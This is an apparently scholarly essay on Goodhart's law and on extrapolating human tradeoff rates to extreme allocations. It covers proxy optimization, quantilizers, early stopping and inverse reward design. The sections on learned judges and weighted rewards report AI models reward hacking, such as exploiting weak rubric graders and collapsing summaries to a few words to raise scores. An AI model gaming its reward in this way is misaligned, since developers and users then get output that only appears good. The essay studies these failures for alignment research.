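"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" divides extremal Goodhart into two types. In model insufficiency, the analyst has fitted too simple a formula, for example by leaving out higher-order terms that are small in the observed range but large outside it. A weighted sum that ignores curvature has this flaw. In a change of regime, the formula is correct where the data are, but the relationship is different elsewhere, as when an ecosystem collapses below a certain size.

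Extremal Goodhart differs from what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, which comes from random errors in the scores. The highest-scoring option probably has a large error in its favour. Suppose the options' true values and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. Then an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The highest-scoring option is usually worth less than its score, but choosing a higher score still gives a better result on average.

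With extremal Goodhart, a higher score can mean a worse result. If the objective is 1.05x + y and true value follows V₃, moving from (500, 500) to (1000, 0) raises the score from 1,025 to 1,050 but eliminates all of the true value. A larger survey near the status quo would reduce the noise in the weights and might change which corner the optimizer chooses, but it would do little to make either corner acceptable.

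### When maximizing a proxy is acceptable

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that people sometimes mistake good decisions for Goodhart failures. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square and doesn't know which of two reward functions is correct. One rewards each turn on the left square, and the other rewards each turn on the right. If the robot thinks the first is slightly more probable, its best plan is to stay on the left forever. Walking back and forth would waste turns, although staying put can look like an overreaction to a small difference in probability. Someone who favoured either function would approve of the plan if they didn't yet know which one the robot would find more probable.

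Armstrong thinks that people need not fear the maximizing of a proxy too much if four conditions hold:

- The optimizer maximizes the average of the candidate value functions, weighted by their probabilities, and not just the most probable one.
- The correct function is among the candidates and doesn't receive an unduly low probability, for example because it is complex.
- The candidates are on comparable scales, so that one doesn't dominate merely because its numbers are larger.
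- If returns diminish, the candidates include this.

He thinks people fear extreme outcomes because they know their own values have diminishing returns, even when their models are linear. With even mildly diminishing returns, the robot would keep visiting both squares.

An analyst who fits a single weighted sum and maximizes it meets none of these conditions, unless the correct value function is linear. Meeting them can change the allocation substantially. Suppose the analyst gives the objective 1.05x + y a probability of 99% and V₃ a probability of 1%, on scales that nearly agree when the two amounts are equal. With a limit of x + y ≤ 1000, the probability-weighted average of the two functions is highest at about (964, 36) instead of at the corner (1000, 0). If the two functions are equally probable, the average is highest at about (512, 488).

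Armstrong acknowledges that the second condition is the hardest to meet. A commenter on his post added that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong shape can cause a milder version of the same problem. Averaging over several shapes helps only if the functions with slowly diminishing returns don't dominate the average. Armstrong proposed rescaling the functions, but he admits that every standard way of doing so introduces its own distortions.

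He also notes that errors do less damage if serving one set of values also serves another, or if the boundary of what is achievable is rounded. He expects flat boundaries to be more common when values directly oppose each other than when they only compete for resources.

### How much optimization it takes

Carlsmith doubts that anyone has worked out how much optimization such failures require. If two sets of values have little in common, even mild optimization for one will produce little of value by the standards of the other. But if they are similar, as when an AI has a slightly wrong idea of honesty, it seems to take more extreme optimization for one to produce a result that is poor by the standards of the other.

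It can take a lot of optimization power to make the outcome worse than the status quo. Cross and colleagues describe an optimizer whose chance of choosing an allocation is proportional to e^(k × score), where k is its power and all allocations are equally likely at k = 0. Suppose it chooses among allocations with x + y = 1000 and scores them with weights of 1.05 for x and 1 for y. The average allocation is (542, 458) at k = 0.01, (807, 193) at k = 0.1 and (980, 20) at k = 1. Under V₃, (980, 20) is much worse than (500, 500) but still as good as 140 of each good. The outcome is worse than a status quo of (10, 10) only when y is below about 0.1, and the average y doesn't fall to that level until k is about 200.

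Carlsmith also questions whether advanced AI systems would optimize so hard. They may not maximize a single function, or they may get nearly all the value they can from a small share of the resources. The second possibility doesn't apply to a weighted sum, because more of a good always adds value. Several powerful agents might also limit one another, although Carlsmith hasn't yet seen a strong argument that this would solve the problem.

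Finding an exact corner solution takes very little computing power. Dantzig's computer found one in the early 1950s, choosing among 500 foods. Its menus did no harm because his wife, Anne, took a few ideas from them and wrote a different diet for him, on which he lost 22 pounds.

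## Tests on AI systems that learn or state human tradeoffs

AI developers train chatbots to maximize objectives fitted to human judgments, so their experiments can show what happens when such objectives are strongly optimized. Researchers have also begun to ask language models for tradeoff rates, because getting thousands of answers from a model costs much less than a survey. Those rates are useful only if they are consistent with one another and with what people want.

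### Optimizing a learned judge

A reward model is the reward function that developers fit to people's choices between answers. They then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Even the choices are imperfect evidence of what people prefer, since human raters respond to the wording of a request as well as its content, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

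Checking whether a reward model's scores stay accurate under optimization takes many human judgments. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a large, fixed reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. When they optimized answers against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

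One of their methods was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Let d measure how far this selection departs from the model's usual answers, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score then closely follows

d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the gold scores up to 60,000. That extrapolation worked, but d grows so slowly that it covered only 30% more distance than the data, and the gold model was available to check it.

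Under regressional Goodhart, ordinary random errors can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues infer that either the errors were unusual or another kind of failure was involved. Training the smaller models on more comparisons reduced the problem. But the gold model was trained on human choices, and may have shared faults with the models that learned from it. If so, some of the damage would not have shown up in the gold score.

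### Weighted sums of several rewards

Developers usually want an answer to have several qualities, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes a weighted sum of rewards as the dominant practical way to combine them. One version uses a rubric, which lists weighted criteria for a particular question. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

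Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model this way on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. They used either a weaker grader or a better one, and had a panel of three stronger AI models from different companies check the results. Early in the medical run with the weaker grader, all three panel models rejected the credit for 39% of the criteria on which the model had newly earned it. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

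Part of the problem remained even with better grading. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

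This may be because criteria that reward an answer for including something had 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. Accuracy and conciseness were therefore nearly left out, like the omitted goods in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, although neither fell to its minimum.

However, the evidence that the answers got worse comes from a panel of AI judges. The panel agrees with human experts on single criteria about as often as the experts agree with each other, but that doesn't show that its overall verdicts are right. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the better grader kept improving until the end of training. That test may be too lenient, since about 76% of its weight is also on criteria that reward answers for including things.

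*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) found losses even in qualities that the summed reward included. In one experiment, a model learned to summarize news articles from a reward that included coverage of the article and faithfulness to it. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, or roughly three words. Faithfulness rose, presumably because so short a summary contains little that could be false, but coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to a corner allocation. In a programming task, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%.

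To test whether combining rewards caused such losses, the researchers trained a model on mathematics problems. Its final accuracy was 53.5% when only accuracy counted, and 35.9% when clarity and conciseness counted as much as accuracy. Another method raised the weight on accuracy during training to 74% of the total, but final accuracy was still only 43.5%.

Other models did better on the same problems. In 19 of 30 training runs, which covered three models and various ways of combining rewards, accuracy fell while another quality improved. The two older models accounted for 18 of those 19 runs. With a plain weighted sum, the newer model lost accuracy under one training algorithm but not another, so the weights alone did not determine the outcome. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can get stuck on whichever qualities are easiest to improve. If so, a stronger optimizer might avoid some of these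 losses.

Lu and Jiang also prove a rule for the effect of a small training step. A quality improves if it has a positive covariance with the weighted sum among the answers the model currently writes, meaning that answers with higher totals also tend to have more of it. If r_m is the reward for quality m and the weights are λ_j, this covariance is

λ₁ Cov(r_m, r₁) + λ₂ Cov(r_m, r₂) + …

Suppose accuracy has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with conciseness. If both have a weight of 1, accuracy's covariance with the weighted sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so accuracy improves. If conciseness's weight rises to 3, the covariance is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so accuracy declines.

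Like a tradeoff rate, the rule describes only the next small step, not where a long series of steps will end. In the news task, coverage collapsed even though it had a negative covariance with the sum for only about 2% of prompts.

Changing the reward weights can also have unexpected effects. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two language models trained to produce process models, which are formal descriptions of how an organization does its work. In the larger language model, pragmatic quality (roughly, how easy the result is to understand) rose and syntactic quality fell whichever aspect of quality the reward emphasized. In the smaller one, giving an aspect extra weight did not improve it.

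All these experiments leave much of the argument against extrapolation untested. The researchers did not derive their weights from people's tradeoff rates, so the results concern what happens when an optimizer maximizes a weighted sum, not whether a survey can supply the right weights. The outcomes were also extreme only as pieces of text, such as a three-word summary of a news article, which anyone can see is useless.

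### The tail of the error

A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount would not change their ranking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias cannot make true quality fall while the score rises. For that to happen, the error must grow as the optimizer selects for higher scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat an option's score as its true value plus a random error. They prove that the effect of selecting high scores depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how probable very large errors are. Suppose half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The table gives the probability that an option with a given score is good. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed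 any size x above 1 with probability 1/x².

| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If the errors in a score are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a high score is good evidence of real value. If the errors are exponentially distributed, selecting more strictly for high scores stops helping, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart. If the errors follow a power law, a score of 100 almost certainly reflects a huge error, and a bad option is nearly as likely to have one as a good option. Selecting more strictly then lowers the expected value, which they call strong Goodhart.

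Under their rule of thumb for errors with heavy tails, choosing only from the top 14% or less can be counterproductive even when score and true value have a correlation of 0.99. Safely choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

In the table, the errors are independent of true value, so the worst that hard selection can do is return an average option. A weighted sum that ignores curvature can do much worse. If the objective is V₁ = x + y but people's values follow V₃ = 2√(xy), the error is

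x + y − 2√(xy) = (√x − √y)².

This is zero when the amounts are equal and 1,000 at (1000, 0). An optimizer picks that worthless corner under a flat limit if x has a slightly higher weight. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the tail of the error depends on the true value, and selecting ever higher scores lowers the expected value without bound.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know in advance when optimization will become harmful, because the tail of the error depends on a true goal that nobody can write down mathematically. They also think strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is convincing for goals as complex as human values, but the second is more speculative because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Developers can still notice a decline once it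 has begun, if people are able to judge the results.

### Exchange rates taken from language models

Language models can also state tradeoffs directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked in both orders and fitted an average value μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

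Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Larger models gave more coherent answers. For the largest, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x) was below 1%.

To derive exchange rates, the researchers varied the amount N of each good, such as the number of lives saved in a country, and fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the values. Setting two curves equal gives the amounts of the two goods that have equal value. The fitted curves imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

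These rates change with the amounts involved, because under a logarithmic curve each further unit adds less. The ratio between amounts of equal value stays constant only if both goods have the same a. If a is 1 for the first good and 1.2 for the second, and b is the same for both, then one unit of the first equals one unit of the second in value, but 1,000 units of the second equal about 3,980 of the first.

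Critics objected that the rates depend heavily on the prompt. The original question about saving lives omitted what would happen to the people in the other option. In an independent rerun, GPT-4o traded 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life with the original wording, but only 1.7 with wording that also specified who would die. The researchers replied that the longer wording describes different states of the world, so the answers need not match. They also agreed that the models have no single value function.

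Other studies also find that models' tradeoffs depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the rate at which models trade money against human life varies by a median factor of 1.89 across deployment contexts. When the prompt had a school setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but in most other settings it did so in none. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience such as waiting, and found that changing the language of the prompt could raise the amount up to a hundredfold.

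The order of a model's preferences is more stable than their strength. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments with different average returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but adding a third option that was clearly worse could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. This is a problem for anyone fitting weights, because weights depend on both the strength and the order of preferences.

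Few of these studies compare models with people, but *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does. It estimated how much models would pay for features of a hotel room. On average, the models valued free cancellation and access to the hotel's club more than human respondents did, and valued the view less.

### Whether any value function fits

A curved value function could explain why a model's tradeoff rate changes with the amount of a good. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' answers fit any value function. They gave six models written descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. In some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In others, they presented two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change to make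 the offers equally good.

One test compares a model's direct answer with separately stated prices. Suppose the model outputs $300 as the most the person would pay for flight A, which costs $220, and $400 as the most they would pay for flight B, which costs $360. Flight A is then a better deal by $40, so when the model is asked directly how much cheaper B must become to match A, its answer should be $40. The other test, much like the adding-up test for surveys, compares a direct answer with a sum of steps. With a third flight C, the difference between A and C should equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

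Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The table shows how often the average answers failed each test. A failure means the 95% confidence interval for the mismatch excluded zero. The last two columns give the typical error, as a share of the average price, that remains after assigning each item its best-fitting value.

| Model | Failures against a sum of steps | Failures against separate prices | Error for flights | Error for hotels |
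|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 5.0% | 44.9% |

Qwen failed least often but had the largest errors for both flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied so much that the tests could not detect many of its inconsistencies. For apartments, the errors ranged from 1.6% to 6.1%. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons with separate prices, depending on the model, the two methods favoured opposite offers by more than chance would explain.

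A more flexible curve would not remove these errors, because the researchers let each item have any value. They assumed only that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which is reasonable for a flight but less so for an apartment that takes up much of someone's income.

Ford and colleagues also split four changes, each to a single feature, into smaller steps. For every model, the average mismatch was larger with eight or sixteen steps than with two. Four examples can't establish a general trend, but they are some evidence against the idea that a distant outcome can be evaluated by adding up many small, easy comparisons.

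The study collected no human answers, so it cannot show which of a model's answers is closer to what the person wants, or whether people would be more consistent than the model. The dispute over the adding-up test suggests they may not be.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Some inconsistencies may come from poor decisions rather than from a model's values. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated values and decision quality together. They gave language models 24 personas that differed in how they prioritized their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these priorities could conflict, including one about managing a shared resource.

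The researchers inferred from the moves how much weight each player gave to the four priorities. They also estimated how often it looked only one step ahead, how much it discounted later consequences, and how reliably it chose the action it valued most. Without these estimates, a player that depletes the shared resource through poor planning would look selfish. Allowing for such errors improved predictions of moves the researchers had not used to fit the model.

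Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 standard tests of preferences, most of them designed to isolate one priority. Weights from these tests did not consistently predict how the models played. Weights estimated from one game did help predict play in the others, which suggests that choices between conflicting goods are better evidence for weights than questions about each good separately. But the estimated weights varied from game to game, even though all three games involved the same four priorities.

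## Ways to use local judgments without trusting them at the extremes

An optimizer needs some guide to what people value, and judgments near the status quo are often the best one available. Developers and analysts could keep using these judgments but limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong for allocations far from the status quo. They could ask people for new judgments as the allocation changes, keep several value functions under consideration, optimize less, or improve the judges and their methods.

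### Asking again on the way

The simplest remedy is to let the optimizer take a limited step, ask people for their tradeoff rates at the new allocation, and refit the weights before the next step.

Suppose people start at (10, 10) and their values follow V₂, under which each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. Each step brings resources for 20 more units of either good, until there are 1,000 units in all. A survey error puts the weight on x at 1.05 instead of 1, so the first 20 units go to x. At (30, 10), people would give up only 0.35 units of y for another unit of x, so the next 20 units go to y. Even if the same error recurs whenever the two amounts are equal, the process ends at (510, 490). The result is the same for people whose values follow V₃, which multiplies the two amounts. People who really value x at 1.05 everywhere will keep saying so, and the optimizer will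 rightly keep adding x, so nobody needs to know beforehand which function is correct.

Asking people for their judgments again can also help when the objective leaves goods out. A fixed proxy drives every omitted good to its minimum, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that changing the proxy can prevent this if the optimizer must also hold the omitted goods constant. Without that restriction, the optimizer could cut an omitted good enormously for a tiny gain in a listed one, however often the proxy changed, so the only safe policy would be to switch the optimizer off at once. In each round of their solution, people list just two goods, the one where extra resources would add the most value and the one where they would add the least. The allocation then converges to the best feasible one.

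In an example of a website with four goods, maximizing a fixed proxy lowers the total value. With an updated proxy, the total reaches its maximum of 20 in four rounds, if each round continues until no further gain is possible.

| Round | Goods in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | Revenue, diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
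| 2 | Engagement, well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that this method requires people to know how much each good adds to true value and to measure every good, since the proxy may have to include any of them. People who could do both would hardly need a proxy. The optimizer must also hold the other goods constant, which is difficult if nobody can measure them.

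These objections are convincing for goods that people leave out because they can't measure them, but less so when the goods are measurable and only the curvature is unknown. Someone who could never write down V₂ may still be able to say how much y they would give up for more x at (30, 10).

The proof also assumes that goods don't have increasing returns, and small steps can fail when they do. Suppose a habitat is worthless below 100 hectares. People who have ten hectares will report that an eleventh is worth nothing, so the optimizer never gets to 100.

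Moving to a new allocation may also change people's preferences. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, as the mug experiments suggest, and values otherwise follow V₃, people anywhere between (333, 667) and (667, 333) on the line x + y = 1000 will refuse to move along it in either direction. Where the process stops then depends on where it started. This bias does little harm, since even the ends of that range are only about 6% worse than (500, 500). It would be worse if a generation grew up with almost no friendship and didn't ask for more. Their answers might mean that friendship matters less than people used to think, or only that this generation doesn't know what it is missing.

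People who have just arrived at a new allocation may also lack experience with it. The bidders in the candy auctions needed three rounds to settle on a price, and learning to live with a different mix of health, knowledge and friendship could take decades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the optimizer to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

Small trials could avoid some of the delay. Suppose a few volunteers live at (10, 1), with a tenth of the usual y. Their rate would be 0.18 under V₂ and 0.10 under V₃, a difference that a survey as precise as the Santiago study could easily detect. Near the status quo, telling these functions apart would take nearly 10,000 households. But the trial couldn't settle whether 1,000 units of x make up for having no y. In the family of functions that contains V₂ and V₃, the answer changes when the volunteers' rate is about 0.109,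 which such a survey couldn't distinguish from 0.10. Volunteers may also care less about y than other people do.

### Keeping several value functions open

An analyst who can't tell which value function is correct can look for an allocation that does reasonably well under all the plausible ones. Suppose x + y can be at most 1,000, and the plausible functions are 1.05x + y and V₃. The table shows how much of the best possible value each allocation achieves under each function.

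| Choice | If 1.05x + y is correct | If V₃ is correct |
|---|---|---|
| (500, 500) | 97.6% | 100% |
| (1000, 0) | 100% | 0% |

Choosing the balanced allocation loses 2.4% of the value if the weighted sum is correct, while choosing the corner loses all of it if V₃ is correct. If these percentage losses are comparable, the corner is the better bet only for someone more than about 97.7% sure of the weighted sum.

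A method from AI research generates the candidates from the objective itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The designer had certain situations in mind and chose a reward that works well in them. If the true weights are w, the method assumes that the probability of the designer writing a particular reward is proportional to

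e^(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in those situations),

where β reflects how good the designer is at the task. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. The robot draws a sample of candidates from this distribution and picks the plan whose worst result under any of them is best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. A designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass writes a reward for maps of dirt and grass. The test maps also contain lava, which the designer forgot. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps, so the candidate rewards give lava different weights, and the cautious robot goes around it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each square. It still avoided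 lava when the reward depended directly on these readings, but did less well when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the familiar terrains.

An allocation without friendship is like the lava in this experiment. Everyone near the status quo has some friendship, so local answers are consistent with many views about losing it entirely. A cautious optimizer would keep some friendship even if the survey provides no evidence of its importance.

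However, this works only if at least one candidate function treats the loss as serious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method can't work well unless it gives some initial probability to roughly the true reward, and they considered only linear rewards. For tradeoffs between goods, a list of weighted sums can leave out the serious loss that the method should guard against. Averaging several weighted sums doesn't help, because the result is another weighted sum, and maximizing it under a linear budget constraint again puts everything into one good.

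Planning for the worst case doesn't necessarily help, because the choice depends on how the analyst scales the candidate value functions as well as on which ones are included. Suppose the candidates are 0.9x + y and 1.1x + y. The plan with the best worst case is (0, 1000), which is worth 1,000 under both. If the analyst divides each function by its weight on x, the plan with the best worst case is now (1000, 0), even though each candidate still ranks all allocations the same way. Minimizing the largest shortfall from each original candidate's best result would give (500, 500). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a similar problem and had to compare each plan with a reference point, such as staying put or the behaviour expected on the original maps.

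Caution also rules out good options. They note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava but also "a giant pot of gold". If the list of candidate functions is broad enough, any large sacrifice of one good for another will score badly on at least one of them. Increasing every good at once remains acceptable, since every candidate ranks (500, 500) above (10, 10). Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss goods that nobody knows how to measure.

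### Optimizing less

A less ambitious optimizer needs less accurate values. As an example of incomplete values, *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI system that has to make money on the stock market, with a goal that ignores whether it causes a crash. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed a less ambitious optimizer called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those competent people would propose, and ranks them by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than choosing the best plan it can find.

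A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the plans people would produce, which limits how much more often it picks a disastrous plan than they would. If one in a million human plans is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. A maximizer picks a disastrous plan every time if that plan scores highest.

The protection depends on the base distribution. The table shows what happens when q is 1%, the score is 1.05x + y and every plan divides 1,000 units between the two goods.

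| Base distribution | Average plan chosen | Value under V₃, as equal amounts of both goods |
|---|---|---|
| Every division equally likely | (995, 5) | 66 of each |
| Normal around (500, 500), standard deviation 50 | (633, 367) | 482 of each |

If people already propose balanced plans, the quantilizer keeps most of that balance without anyone having to describe it. But it can't choose a plan that nobody would propose. If people starting at (10, 10) can think only of ways to get to about (12, 12), the quantilizer never gets near (500, 500).

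The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains when quantilization is the best choice. Suppose a plan's true value is its score minus some hidden harm, and human plans do at most k of harm on average. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction q of those plans then does at most k/q of expected harm. If q is chosen well, no other strategy guarantees a higher expected true value, though the best q may be 100%, which means imitating people. If k is 1 and q is 10%, the top tenth of plans must score at least 9 points above average to make up for the extra harm they might do.

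If no plan can do more than a fixed amount of harm, maximizing may be better. If hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only imitation has a guarantee. Good and bad effects may cancel out across human plans as a whole but not in the top tenth. According to the post, it is still uncertain whether important real tasks meet the conditions for quantilizing.

Another approach is to maximize the proxy but stop early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on proxies in small simulated worlds where they knew the true reward. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. They proved that stopping in time can prevent this fall if the developer knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treating both as vectors of weights. The developer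 stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times what it would be if movement in every direction were possible.

The rule prevented every fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. In about four-fifths of the experiments there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. If the true θ is larger than the developer thinks, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

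The rule works well in the example of two goods. If the optimizer starts at (10, 10) and always moves in the direction that raises 1.05x + y fastest, it reaches the limit x + y = 1000 at about (512, 488). Without the rule, it would then move along the limit to the corner. The rule stops it at (512, 488) if θ is above 1.4 degrees, the angle between weights of 1.05 to 1 and equal weights, and this result is almost perfect under V₃.

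However, this success depends partly on the units. If the analyst measures y in units a tenth as large, the fastest route leans much further towards x and reaches the limit at about (981, 19), which is worth the same under V₃ as 137 of each good. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance in terms of how often an agent takes each action, which has a natural unit, unlike health or friendship. Their proof also covers only true rewards that are linear in these frequencies, so it protects against wrong weights but not against missing curvature.

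In Neth's version of stopping, which he calls "chill optimization", people build the best proxy they can, optimize it until things get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. They don't need to know θ, only whether true value is rising or falling. Neth warns that even this can be hard to tell, because harm may appear only after a delay and a decline may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. For an AI system, the plan also assumes that people can still switch it off.

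A decline can also be too gradual to notice at first. Under V₃, moving from (512, 488) to (600, 400) lowers value by only 2%. People are more likely to notice the 20% loss at (800, 200), but by then more than half of y is gone.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the broadest argument for limiting optimization. It compares an agent that maximizes a fixed objective defined over outcomes with two baselines. The first baseline agent acts without any information and is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over. The second competently maximizes an arbitrary objective and is usually disastrous. The paper counts any result below a chosen level between these baselines as a catastrophe, and proves a lower bound on how much information about people's values the objective must contain to avoid one.

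Suppose values run up to 1, the safe level is 0.5, and maximizing an arbitrary objective reliably gives about 0.01. If even a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome only one time in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 million choices, which is a lot but not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective must cover a huge number of outcomes.

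The main theorem shows how much information people would have to supply without extrapolation. It assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and an extension allows such inferences only within separate groups of similar outcomes. Because these assumptions largely rule out extrapolation, the theorem can't show that extrapolation fails.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even with very little information, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree can do better than the harmless baseline, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The law doesn't give developers a way to find the right degree of optimization, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI system's capabilities limits the value it can produce. They suggest continually updating the objective as an alternative, but don't establish when that would prevent a catastrophe.

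### Improving the judge

The other remedies work around people's mistakes, but some mistakes are easy to correct. Swing weighting helps people notice the range they are judging, and the values they state depend more on the amount on offer when they know all the options beforehand. Groups that have time to discuss a question can catch arithmetic mistakes and raise considerations that one person would miss.

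Expert panels are most useful for questions of fact. In Jones's model of AI risk, specialists could correct the linear approximation's assumption about how well spending works without asking anyone about values. That correction alone roughly halves the recommended spending. An ecologist can explain what would happen to crops without insects, but that doesn't make the ecologist an authority on how much human health would make up for the loss of a species.

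In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill wrote that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. This standard works for comparing poetry with a simple game, but no one has experienced a thousand times as much knowledge as people have now.

Philosophers have therefore appealed to hypothetical judges. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. On these views, the correct tradeoff rate at an extreme allocation is the one an idealized judge would give.

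Reflection can supply some new evidence about extreme allocations. People can imagine a life without friends and judge it as a whole, instead of multiplying the value of one friend by a number. They can also test a rule against their other beliefs, as Yudkowsky does with his chain from torture to dust specks. But these methods rarely settle an exact tradeoff rate, and people who reflect carefully may still disagree.

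Idealization still requires extrapolation, but about the person instead of the goods, because someone has to work out what the idealized judge would say. A model of how a person would change with more knowledge must be based on how they think and change now. Suppose two models predict the same answers to every question the person has faced, but in one, learning more makes the person care more about variety, and in the other it makes them care less. We can't tell from present evidence which model is right, just as we couldn't tell the curvature in the value of quiet from the Santiago survey.

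The meaning of "full information" may be unclear. David Sobel argued in 1994 that one person may be unable to know what many different lives are like from the inside, because experiencing some of them requires not having known the others. The order in which people hear arguments could also affect what they conclude.

The best defence of idealization is that it specifies an aim, even if nobody can calculate the result. An optimizer that aimed at what people would want after reflection, and allowed for its uncertainty about this, would have a reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible changes. But the protection would then come from asking people again and keeping several value functions under consideration, so idealization would have the same weaknesses as those methods.

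### How much each remedy relies on distant judgments

| Remedy | Judgment about unfamiliar allocations | When people make it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | Tradeoff rates at each new allocation | After reaching it |
| Several value functions | Which value functions are possible, and how to compare them | Beforehand |
| Quantilizing | How much hidden harm familiar plans do | Beforehand |
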